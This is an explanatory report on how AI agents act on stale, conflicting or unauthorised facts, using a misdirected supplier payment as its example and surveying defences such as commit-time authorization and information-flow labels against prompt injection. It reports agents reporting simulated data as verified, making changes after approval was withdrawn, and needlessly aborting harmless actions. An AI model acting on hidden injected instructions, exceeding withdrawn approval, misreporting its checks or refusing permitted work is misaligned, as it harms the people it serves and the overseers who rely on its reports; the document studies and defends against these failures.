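The models therefore responded to the label, but a competing statement kept about half its effect on the score when it was labelled untrusted. Changing the label changed the action in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one. Most of the changes in the competing cases were improvements. Relabelling the statement as untrusted corrected 4.0% of actions and made 1.2% wrong.

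The rise in wrong actions from 6.7% to 9.5% is a more direct measure of failed isolation. Untrusted statements that supported the right choice produced no such rise, so the longer prompt was probably not the cause. The effect varied widely between models. Errors rose from 2.0% to 6.0% in Qwen3-30B and from 20.5% to 28.1% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but fell slightly in Qwen3-4B.

These results come from prompts that stated which sources had authority. Untrusted competing statements led to wrong actions 14.9% of the time without this policy and 9.5% with it. Mistral-Small improved most with the policy, from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite did not improve. However, the policy also reduced errors from competing statements labelled trusted, and the models' actions were about as sensitive to the label without it. The policy may have made the models warier of competing statements in general without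 making them better at obeying the labels.

Liao and colleagues also tested the effect of missing evidence by removing one valid piece from the full task, then removing all the invalid evidence too. In 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, the model was right with all the evidence, wrong once the valid piece was removed, and right again once the invalid evidence was also removed. In one task, the user authorises two bags on a flight, but an old preference is for four. Qwen3-4B chose two at first, four when the authorisation was removed, and two again when the old preference was also removed.

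This pattern ties the error to the unauthorised evidence, but it includes only the cases where that evidence did harm. When a valid piece of evidence was removed, Qwen3-4B's total error rate was 26.5% with the invalid evidence and 27.7% without it, so the invalid evidence did not increase errors overall. Many of the reduced prompts may also have lacked the information needed for any correct answer, in which case the agent should have asked for it.

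The researchers also scored the right choice under all 256 combinations of the eight pieces to find which ones affected the score jointly. Combinations with invalid evidence accounted for more of these joint effects than chance would predict when other evidence was missing, but not when nearly all of it was present. The excess also disappeared in a comparison with other competing evidence of the same kind, so it may reflect competition rather than a lack of authority.

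All the models in the main experiments were open-weight, and the two whose actions changed most with the label, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, date from 2024. The label was also a line of text, whereas a real agent might learn a source from the tool that returned the result. Authority proved hard to judge even with written instructions. Three outside annotators relabelled a sample of 2,400 items and reached a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their consensus matched the original labels 79% of the time. A company that wants its agent to respect authority first has to decide which sources are authoritative for each field.

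### Old and new facts side by side

Dates seem easier for models to follow than authority, because the later of two dates is not a matter of opinion. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with numbered statements, where a higher number meant a newer fact. In the prompt, the researchers told the models that newer statements replace older ones. For each of 74 questions, they built two contexts of four statements. One contained the current fact and three unrelated facts. In the other, the outdated version of the current fact replaced one of the unrelated facts.

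Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered every question correctly when the current fact appeared with only unrelated facts. When the outdated fact was included, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and all of the models' 50 wrong answers gave the old value. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 100 questions also fell, from 45% to 32%, when it received up to 512 tokens of retrieved evidence instead of 64, even though the current fact was always there.

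The choice of facts may explain much of this. Many of the updates are false, such as a statement that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the outdated version names the true author, Beaumarchais. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on what it learned in training rather than on the older statement. That would not happen with Northgate's account number, which was not in the model's training data.

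Dates worked much better on real facts. Murshed gave models the results of a search that nearly always put the current statement first, with outdated versions below it. Without dates, Qwen2.5-14B answered 32.7% of questions correctly and GLM-4.6 answered 68.4%. With a year beside each statement, they reached 98.3% and 95.7%. When dates were hidden, switching from an ordinary search to one sorted by date lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 55.8% to 32.9% and raised GLM-4.6's by a few points, even though the sorted search put the current statement first far more often.

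The labels also have to reach the model. In a test on 150 facts, Murshed found that the memory engine Graphiti marked most outdated facts as ended, but its default search did not use the marks. Listing the facts still marked as valid before the others raised the accuracy of the answers from 59.3% to 89.3%.

### Letting a rule choose

If the rule for choosing between facts is known, ordinary software can apply it. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tried this on the same kind of numbered statements. They compared three ways of answering 400 questions with GPT-4o mini:

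| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model reads the search results and answers | 67.2% |
| The model lists every statement that could answer the question, then picks the newest | 76.0% |
| The model makes the list, and code picks the newest | 78.0% |

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*. The current version concludes that comparing the numbers was rarely the difficulty. Most of the gain came with listing the candidates first, though the direct method also used a different prompt and more random output. When the list held at least two candidates, code chose correctly in 95.6% of cases and the model in 89.8%. Code also makes the same choice every time from the same list, and people can inspect its rule.

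However, a fixed rule can be wrong for some questions. On 45 questions about updated facts in long conversations, the list-and-code method answered 26 correctly and the direct method 29, a difference that could easily be chance. One question asked for a person's previous status, but the rule returned the current one. A rule about dates also can't determine which statements are relevant. Reddy and Challaram examined about 30 errors and found that roughly half came from confusing the subject or misreading the relation between subject and value.

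Always keeping the newest entry would also send the payment to account 63. A more cautious rule can leave a conflict unresolved. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes software that settles conflicts between agents' entries without a language model. It made 68% fewer wrong replacements than always keeping the newest entry did on one set of questions, and 45% fewer on another. But it decided fewer cases, so a person or another system still has to resolve the rest.

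Models do not always handle conflicting information well. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested models on conflicts that the available information could not settle, and found that they were weakest at asking for clarification. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had models list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. On claims with conflicting evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra gave 27 one-sided verdicts, 18 of them after listing evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same in 23 of 33 cases.

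Once somebody has settled a conflict, the company should record the outcome. *MoM* (2026) tested cases where two reports put an object in different places and a later check showed which was right. A model that read the raw reports detected the conflict 96.4% of the time, but gave the right location after the check only 57.1% of the time. With a stored resolution, it was right 97.9% of the time.

### Contradicting evidence that goes unused

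In longer tasks, an agent may come across evidence of its own mistake and carry on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines the full logs of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they received it but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but continued unchanged. In one of those 19, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

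One system, Magentic-One, had contradicting evidence in 90% of its 29 failed runs. The paper's text describes this evidence as unused, but its table counts all contradicting evidence, whether or not it was used. Failures also had causes other than ignored evidence. In 55% of the Magentic-One runs, the surrounding software supplied a final answer that no agent had produced, typically after the model provider's content filter had stopped the run.

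The study covers only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents overlook contradicting evidence. Agents that use such evidence in time tend to succeed, and their runs would not be in the sample. The logs come from collections published in 2025, so they predate the models of late 2026. Claude, an AI model, annotated the logs, and nobody has yet measured how well its annotations agree with those of human readers.

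An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. A response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the mistaken belief. If Northgate's bank rejected a payment to account 41, such an agent might try again the next day or split the payment in two, without checking whether the account was still right.

### Stronger models and scattered labels

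The models in the tests of obsolete facts and authority are well behind those that companies could use in late 2026. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, tested newer ones on the records of an invented company with 250 customers and thousands of calls, tickets and documents. They ran six models in two agent programs, three times each, so every question had 36 attempts. Three of the questions required choosing between records that looked equally good:

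- Two sales systems give different amounts for the same deal, and a field in one of them names the other as the system of record. Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly in all six attempts and GPT-6 Astra in one of six. The other four models always failed.
- A customer received three renewal offers and signed one. Each offer states the last day its price holds, and only one was still valid on the day of signing. One attempt in 36 was correct.
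- The company has an old plan of engineering work that stopped changing on a certain day, and a live one. No attempt was correct.

The agents with the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, searched less on the questions about offers and plans than on any others, and never declined to answer them. They may have taken the first plausible record and stopped. Gruenbaum and colleagues did not keep the answers, so it is unclear whether the agents missed the dates or found them and drew the wrong conclusion. The test covers only one company, and nobody has measured how well people would do on it. Still, the test is much closer to office work than a short prompt with a label on every line, and GPT-6 Sol's near-perfect use of sources and dates in such prompts may not carry over.

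There is still a good case for leaving more of the judgement to the model. Outdated facts misled Qwen3-14B far less than they misled Qwen2.5-7B, and code was only slightly better than GPT-4o mini at picking the newest candidate from a clean list. In the tests of open decisions and later news, Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the date errors that smaller models made. A more capable model can also recognise that a footnote about prices is relevant to a renewal, which no rule about dates will do. A company that adds rules instead has to write and maintain each one, and any of them may fail on a case nobody foresaw.

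These results concern noticing and weighing, however, and provide little evidence about isolation in the newest models. Liao and colleagues needed token probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold, to compute their scores. Comparing the actions requires only the model's output, so somebody could run that part of the audit on GPT-6 or Claude Fable.

Even if models improved on average, payments would still be at risk, because people who send false bank details can try many times. If a model accepts one in 1,000 such emails, a fraudster who sends 1,000 different ones has about a 63% chance of success, assuming each attempt is independent. Software that never lets an account number from an unconfirmed email reach the payment form will stop all of them, however persuasive the wording.

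## Checking a fact before acting on it

Software can keep account numbers from unconfirmed emails out of the payment form without relying on the model's judgement. A payment needs several more such checks. The company can run them when the agent decides to pay, but it should run them again at the commit, the last moment when a refusal can prevent a mistake.

### Testing account 41

Before an agent acts on a fact, software can require it to meet five conditions:

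1. The fact still has support after the software sets the tokens of all disallowed sources to zero.
2. The date of the action falls within the fact's valid time.
3. The fact's age is within a limit that depends on what is at stake.
4. The match between the fact and the person or thing in question is secure.
5. One of the remaining sources has the authority to settle this decision.

Disallowed sources include anything the company has withdrawn or doesn't trust, such as an email from an unknown address. The fifth condition is stricter, because a source the company trusts may still have no authority over payments.

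Suppose the company accepts signed bank letters and allows bank details to be up to 180 days old. Account 41 then gives these results:

| Condition | Account 41 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The letter and the match remain (qm) | Pass |
| Valid time | 10 June is before 1 September | Pass |
| Age | 98 days on 8 June, 100 days on 10 June | Pass |
| Match | The names and tax numbers agree | Pass |
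| Authority | The company's rules accept the letter | Pass |

If the test runs on 8 June for an action on 10 June, it has to check whether the letter will still be valid on 10 June. Otherwise, a letter that expires on 9 June would pass.

Account 41 meets all five conditions on both days, but the money still goes to the wrong account. The conditions all rely on the company's own records, which didn't include the change until 12 June, so reading the register and the letter again would have given the same answer. The bank could have confirmed that account 41 was open, but a supplier can change accounts without closing the old one. Only a new enquiry to Northgate between 1 June and the payment could have revealed the change.

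### The gap between check and use

If a clerk had recorded Northgate's notice on 9 June, account 41 would have passed the test on 8 June and failed it on 10 June. An agent that ran the test only when it decided to pay, on 8 June, would have paid the old account despite the notice. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a program checks a condition and then acts on the result after the condition has changed.

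Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined how many of an agent's tasks leave room for such errors. They started from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack (workplace messaging) environments, and kept the 66 that required at least two tool calls. In 56 of these, one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it being unchanged. This figure counts the tasks where an error is possible, whether or not the information changes between the calls.

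They tested three defences with GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later reduced the number of plans with a gap from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for pairs of tools that could create a gap and stopped the agent before it used the second. It recognised 25% of the risky sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, but only 14% of those in the agent's plans.
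- Fusing two tool calls into one operation reduced the average time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tasks.

With all three defences, the share of completed runs that contained a gap fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% seems low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were risky. It may omit most gaps and count only those the monitor recognised, since 14% of 55 is about eight tasks, or 12% of 66.

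Fusing had the largest effect, but it removes only the time the model spends between two calls. The Northgate payment waited two days after the agent's decision, so the software that releases the payment has to repeat the test.

### Conditional writes and leases

A conditional write succeeds only if a record has not changed since the software read it. On the web, the server sends a version tag with the record, and the software returns the tag with its update. The server makes the update only if the returned tag matches the record's current tag. Fielding and Reschke (2014), in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, describe this as a way to prevent "lost updates", in which one program overwrites another's change without having seen it. If the tags differ, the server rejects the update with error code 412 (http.dev, *If-Match*), and the software has to read the record again.

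Servers don't have to support this condition, as Thomson (2025) agreed on the mailing list of the group that maintains the HTTP standard. A company should therefore confirm that a server rejects outdated tags before relying on it. A tag also protects only the resource it belongs to. The draft proposal *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026) notes that ordinary tags don't cover an update that spans several resources. For example, Northgate's account number is in the company's register, but the payment takes place at the bank, which can't tell whether the register has changed.

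A lease instead keeps the record unchanged while the software acts. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. In the paper's design for shared files, once a server has granted a lease on a file, nobody can change the file until the holder approves or the lease expires. The company's payment software could take a ten-second lease on Northgate's register entry. A clerk who tried to enter a new account during that time would have to wait.

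Short leases limit the harm if the holder crashes, because the server that granted the lease waits seconds instead of hours for it to expire. Longer leases need fewer renewals. In the file system that Gray and Cheriton studied, a ten-second lease cut the number of messages needed to keep copies consistent by 90%, and longer terms reduced it little further. The holder must stop relying on the lease slightly early, to allow for message delays and differences between its clock and the server's.

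Both methods work only if whoever controls the fact cooperates. The company can lock its own register, but Northgate won't postpone changing banks because a customer is about to pay.

### Authorization at the moment of commit

An agent can also act on a fact that is still true after somebody has withdrawn permission to act on it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization, which requires a complete and current justification for the exact action at the moment it takes effect. The justification has five parts:

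| Part | Requirement | Northgate payment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact action | A manager approved the payment and has not withdrawn approval |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval are still current | Northgate's record is the version that the manager saw |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps are complete | The warehouse has confirmed the delivery |
| Binding | The request matches the approved action | The supplier, account and amount are the same |
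| Eligibility | The agent's route to the action is still open | Nobody has cancelled the agent's task |

All five parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose manager A approves the payment when Northgate's record is at version 7. A clerk then adds a note that some goods were missing, which creates version 8. Manager B reads the note and approves the payment anyway, but later withdraws that approval. Checking each part separately would turn up a live approval from A and a current record from B's justification. But A's approval, the only one left, was given before the missing goods were recorded.

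The provenance algebra shows the error. Let a and b stand for the two approvals, and v₇ and v₈ for the two versions being current. The valid justifications are

av₇ + bv₈

while the separate checks calculate

(a + b)(v₇ + v₈)

The second expression also contains av₈, a combination that no manager approved. If a and v₈ are 1 and all other variables are 0, the first expression equals 0 and the second equals 1.

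Santos-Grueiro's software, COMMITGATE, applies the rule as follows:

1. The agent submits the exact action and the identifiers of one or more possible justifications. It can't write the evidence itself. The services that hold the approvals and records supply signed claims.
2. For each justification, COMMITGATE checks that every required part is present, comes from a service entitled to supply it, and names the same justification. It then looks up the current state and compares the request with the approved action.
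3. It selects the first justification that passes. If none does, it refuses the action and reports whether evidence was missing or no longer valid.
4. The component that makes the action permanent repeats the selection in the same indivisible step as the action.

Step 4 covers a withdrawal that comes after step 3. If one service holds the approvals and another the records, neither can lock the other's data. The approval service then issues a reservation, a single-use permission for the exact action that soon expires. Santos-Grueiro compared this with simpler protections on changes to support tickets:

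| Protection | Owner withdraws approval before the check | Owner withdraws approval after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional write on the ticket | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| The client rechecks the approval and the ticket | Refused | Change goes through |
| COMMITGATE with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

All 15 runs in each cell gave the same result. The conditional write failed because withdrawing an approval doesn't alter the ticket. In these runs, the owner always withdrew approval before the service issued a reservation. A reservation already issued remains usable until it expires, so a company that needs withdrawals to take effect immediately would also need a way to cancel reservations.

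Real products have had both kinds of failure that the rule addresses. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, which are notices of flaws that vendors have fixed, for the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12, the approval never covered what the product did, so checking for stale facts would not have prevented the failure. For example, OpenClaw treated an approval for a command in one directory as an approval for the same command in another. An approval to "pay Northgate" that names no account or amount has the same weakness. In the other five, the facts changed after the approval, as when somebody rewrote an approved script.

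Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is across products.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents respect a withdrawal without such software. Five models worked on 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. The agent received no signal, a notice, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 36, that each model completed by making an unauthorised change:

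| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safety filter refused some of the requests.

The test's design partly determines the "no signal" figures. In 22 of the 36 cases, the agent's tools couldn't reveal the change, so completing the task was bound to be unauthorised. In the other 14, rereading a record would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made eight unauthorised changes and Sonnet nine. The three strongest models almost always obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool. A company should therefore tell the agent about a withdrawal instead of expecting the agent to look for it. The company still needs the check at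 commit, because an approval can end after the agent last looked.

Commit-time authorization would still have allowed the payment to account 41, because on 10 June the approval was in force and the records had not changed since the manager saw them.

### Labels that limit what data can influence

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and uses the labels to restrict what the data may influence. It is mainly a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in an email, file or web page. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design with two kinds of label. One records who may read the data, and the other records whether the data is trusted.

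FIDES treats anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data as untrusted. This is stricter than the provenance algebra, in which a conclusion supported by a trusted source stays trusted even if an untrusted source also supports it. Since software can't trace which text shaped a model's answer, FIDES assumes that all of it did. It allows an important action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it was based on trusted data. The policy can also require that details such as the account number come from trusted data.

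Under this rule alone, an agent that read one untrusted email could not make any payments for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted text with a variable, a name that stands for the text. The model that plans the task can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text. A second model, which has no tools, can read the text and answer a question about it. Restricting that answer to yes or no leaves little room for hidden instructions.

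CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) takes a similar approach. Its planning model writes the whole plan as a program before it sees any outside data. Either design could let an agent forward the 20 June email about account 63 to a colleague but stop it from entering that number in the payment form.

These restrictions also stop legitimate work. With GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues measured the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

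| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

But the checks stopped every attack that broke the policy, while the agent without them allowed 152. They lowered completion of banking tasks because many require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

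CaMeL's checks similarly reduce the number of tasks it completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 67% to 71% of banking tasks without its checks and 37.5% with them. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own, less restrictive design. Task completion in another system, *SPA* (2026), fell from 53% to 29% with label checks on, mostly because the checks didn't allow untrusted tool results to be used as details of an action. The attacks in AgentDojo are now dated, and according to *APPA* (2026), the strongest models resist them without any defence. The benchmark is therefore still useful for measuring how much labels reduce task completion, but much less useful for measuring how well they protect against attacks.

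Some tasks require untrusted data, such as finding a friend's payment details on the friend's website and sending them $50. The usual solution is endorsement, an explicit decision to treat a particular piece of data as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes an agent that writes endorsements into its plan before it reads any outside data. Using Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with endorsement and 62.5% without it.

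Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on that agent succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attack had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't prevent this, because the user chose to trust the file. A forged bank letter would also get through if a clerk had accepted it as genuine.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that most measurements of the drawbacks of label checks rely on an unfair comparison. These measurements compare an agent with label checks and no human help to an unprotected agent that, in practice, would need a person to approve each important action. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19 and had a similar completion rate. Fewer requests also make people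 less likely to tire of them and approve without reading.

Endorsing data can make further approvals unnecessary. If an email lists ten things to do, a person can endorse the email once instead of approving each action. The company could likewise endorse a supplier's confirmed bank details once and let the agent use them for several invoices, until the details became too old.

Labels also cost money. With *SPIDES* (2026), a label system for agents that use web browsers, the average task cost $0.37 to $1.42, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without it. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that the loss of completed tasks grows with the number of tool calls, and that giving sensitive tools to separate agents can reduce it. For example, a company could have one agent read supplier emails and another, which never sees them,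 make payments.

A fact can keep its trusted label after it goes out of date. The bank letter was rightly labeled trusted on 2 March, and it still had that label on 10 June, when its information was out of date.

### When a check pays for itself

A company can't telephone every supplier about every fact. A check is worth making if

P × L > C

where P is the probability that the fact is stale, L is the loss that the check would avoid, and C is the cost of checking. At the earlier estimate of 0.08 account changes a year, P was about 2.1% for account 41 on 8 June. For an unrecoverable payment of $1,000, a call would therefore have saved $21 on average, well above its cost of $5.

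The rule also gives the age limit for the third condition of the test. If changes occur at a constant rate λ, a check starts to pay when the fact reaches the age

t = −(1/λ) ln(1 − C/L)

For a $5 call and the same rate of change, the limits are:

| Possible loss | Age at which a call pays |
|---|---|
| $50 | 481 days |
| $200 | 116 days |
| $1,000 | 23 days |
| $20,000 | 1 day |

The 180-day limit was therefore much too long for a $1,000 invoice. With a 23-day limit, account 41 would have failed the test, and the call that followed would have revealed account 88. For a $200 invoice, the company would have been right not to call, but would still have lost the money. The rule lowers the average cost but doesn't prevent every mistake.

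L should include only what the check can save. If the bank could recover half the money, or if Northgate's staff would mention a new account only half the time, the average saving on the $1,000 invoice falls to about $11. The estimate of P is less certain because it uses the average for all suppliers, and a supplier that has just announced a merger is more likely to change accounts. The caller must also use a phone number the company already had, since a forged invoice may carry the forger's number.

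A fact checked when the agent decides may still change before it acts, and this risk sets the freshness ceiling. The chance that a bank account changes within two days is about 0.04%, an expected loss of $0.44 on a $1,000 invoice, so a second call on 10 June would not be worthwhile. For a price that lasts 30 days on average, the two-day risk is about 6%. If an outdated price would cost the company $40 and an automatic query costs a cent, the agent should query the price again just before it orders.

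### Delays, needless refusals and facts that nobody can check

Checks within the company's own systems take almost no time. COMMITGATE added less than a millisecond on average to a process of about 50 milliseconds. Calling a supplier may take a day, and any late-payment fee belongs in C. If waiting adds $30 in fees, the call costs $35 in total and is no longer worth making for the $1,000 invoice. The company can avoid most of this cost by calling when the invoice arrives. Calling a week earlier adds only about $1.50 of risk from the seven extra days in which the account might change.

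A check can also block safe actions. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, models received the result of a software check on whether the evidence for an action was still valid, and they could only commit or abort. GPT-5.6 Sol aborted all 54 harmless actions because the test didn't let it recheck the evidence. Sonnet 5.5 aborted 32 of them. Qwen2.5-7B aborted none, but it also went ahead with 207 of the 215 actions that the software marked invalid. In the study of withdrawn approvals, by contrast, the software check refused none of the valid changes that the agents submitted. This favours letting software make the final decision when the rule is clear.

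Software can also be too strict if its conditions are too broad. In another test, an approval applied to one version of a whole record, so the software refused valid actions after an irrelevant field changed. The condition for paying Northgate should depend on its account number and the state of the invoice, not on its telephone number. Simultaneous actions can block one another. When 16 programs tried to update the same record at once, the first update created a new version and the other 15 failed, however long their reservations lasted.

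A refusal does less harm if the agent has another permitted option. In a set of coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro withdrew approval to publish a finished change to a live system. The instructions named a test system, with its own approval, as the alternative. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 published to the test system in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. A payment agent could similarly prepare the transfer, leave it unsent and ask an employee to call Northgate.

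Some facts can't be checked again. The manager who gave a spoken approval may have left the company, or a supplier may not answer. The company then has to find another authoritative source, choose an action it can reverse, or have an authorized person accept the risk, because labeling the fact "unverified" doesn't make it safer to use. If Northgate doesn't answer, the company can hold the $1,000 and write to say that it will pay once the account is confirmed, which gives Northgate a good reason to reply.

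## Auditing a decision after the action

By late June, the company knows that its $1,000 went to an account Northgate had stopped using. An auditor who saw none of this happen must work out whether the fault lay with the agent, the company's rules or a delay in recording the notice. That requires answers to five questions:

1. What information did the agent have in front of it?
2. What did the company have on record at the time?
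3. Which facts did the decision depend on?
4. Which source had the authority to settle it?
5. What else did later changes affect?

An as-of query answers the question about the company's records, and stored links between facts and conclusions show what the notice affected. The other three questions are easy to confuse because they can concern the same few documents, but their answers can differ.

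### Retrieved, cited, relied on and authorised

Suppose the agent retrieved the register entry, the bank letter and the match, and gave this reason with its payment request: "Account 41, as listed in the supplier register." The evidence then falls into four overlapping groups:

| Evidence | Meaning | How the auditor finds out | For account 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The software put it in the model's context | Read the log | Register entry, bank letter, match |
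| Cited | The agent named it as a reason | Read the agent's output | Register entry |
| Relied on | The decision would have been different without it | Remove it and run the decision again | Unknown until tested |
| Authorised | The company's rules let it settle the decision | Read the rules in force that day | Bank letter |

Entry 41 expired on 1 June, so it couldn't justify a payment on 10 June. The citation still looks sound because the register exists and contains that entry. The letter could justify the payment, but the agent didn't mention it.

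*From Agent Traces to Trust* sorts such records into three kinds by origin. Software records some links as they happen, such as which documents it gave the model. A person or another model infers others afterwards, such as whether a document supports a claim. The agent declares the rest, for example by citing a source. Declared links are the weakest kind because the agent can cite a source that doesn't support its claim or leave out one that does.

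The same applies to a model's written reasoning, which is text the model produced, not an observation of the computation behind its answer. A model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored memory it never mentions. Similarly, in the source-swapping experiments, some models correctly named the more reliable source but gave its record no weight in their choices.

For a designer who wants an auditor to be able to reconstruct an agent's actions, the survey recommends spending the budget on the ability to rerun decisions and on a written procedure for judging whether evidence supports a claim. It advises against spending the budget on recording every token, because an ordinary log of each step already shows what the model received and produced, and more detail would not show what made a difference to the decision.

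### Removing a fact and running the decision again

To test what the agent relied on, the auditor can restore the exact context of 8 June, remove a fact and let the model decide again. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so each version needs several runs. Suppose 20 runs of each give these results:

| Removed | Paid into account 41 | Stopped to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0 |
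| Register entry | 20 | 0 |
| Bank letter | 14 | 6 |
| Both | 0 | 20 |

In the 20 runs without the letter, the agent had only the expired register entry to rely on, so it should have stopped every time. It paid in 14 of them. The auditor has therefore found that this agent often accepts an expired entry, a fault the payment itself didn't reveal.

Removing one fact at a time can also miss facts the agent relied on. If the agent had paid in all 20 runs without the letter, each record would have seemed irrelevant, although the agent needed one or the other. Testing every combination of n facts takes 2ⁿ versions, or 8 for three facts and over a million for 20. The auditor can use the provenance expression to choose which combinations to test. For two routes, pm and qm, the auditor can remove p and q together, or m alone, since either removal breaks both routes.

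A rerun has other limits:

- It shows how the model tends to behave, not what caused its answer on 8 June.
- It can miss small effects. If removing the register entry changed 10% of decisions, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing no change in 20 runs.
- It needs the same model, which the provider may have withdrawn, and saved copies of what the tools returned. A new search of the company's records in late June would return account 88.
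- It doesn't show that a fact justified the decision. The agent may pay 41 even without the match, although the payment has no basis unless the invoice came from this Northgate.

The survey also distinguishes facts that influence whether an agent acts from facts that influence how it acts. The invoice was the agent's only reason to pay anyone, while the letter may have affected only which account it paid. An auditor who compares only the account numbers would miss a case where the agent should not have paid at all.

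### W3C PROV and PROV-AGENT

The auditor can do none of this unless the company kept a suitable record. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a general format with three kinds of object:

- an entity is a piece of data, such as the bank letter or the payment request;
- an activity is something that happened, such as a search or a payment;
- an agent is a person, organisation or program responsible for an activity, so the term covers the clerk and the manager as well as the AI agent.

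Named links connect entities, activities and agents. An activity "used" one entity and "generated" another, and an entity may be "derived from" an earlier one or "attributed to" an agent.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends this format to AI agents. It adds the AI agent as a type of PROV agent, and tool uses and language model calls as types of activity. The record of a model call includes the prompt, the model's name, provider and settings, and the response, which is attributed to the AI agent. If a tool's result depended on a model call, the record links the two. To record inputs and outputs automatically, a developer adds a one-line marker to each tool and wraps the language model in a small piece of software.

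Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the effect of different settings, and software scores them. An agent using GPT-4o then chooses the settings for the next layer, partly on the basis of its earlier choices. The resulting graph can answer five kinds of query:

1. What led to a given decision, back to the first sensor data?
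2. For a given layer, what did the agent choose, from which options and with what stated reasoning?
3. Which prompt and response lay behind a surprising decision?
4. Which later steps did a decision feed into?
5. Where did an error start, and where did it spread?

Souza and colleagues demonstrated these queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. They did not measure how accurate the answers were or how much overhead the recording added.

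The queries about influence also return too much. They follow "used" links, which show that an earlier result was available to a later step but not whether it affected that step. Each layer's decision uses the previous one, so a query about an error at layer 2 of a 1,000-layer print returns all 998 later decisions, including any that would have been the same without the error. According to the survey, PROV also has no link for "supports" or "contradicts", because it records how data came about and doesn't compare what the data means. An auditor who needs those links has to add them using their own judgement.

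### Protecting the record from changes

A log is append-only if the software can add entries but not alter or delete them. That rule protects little if the company under audit controls the software. The company can make changes detectable by chaining the entries with hashes. If eₙ is the nth entry and H is the hash function, then the hash stored with it is

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Changing the fifth entry changes its hash and every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so every day the company should send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. If an entry covered by that hash were changed later, the recomputed hash would no longer match the outsider's copy.

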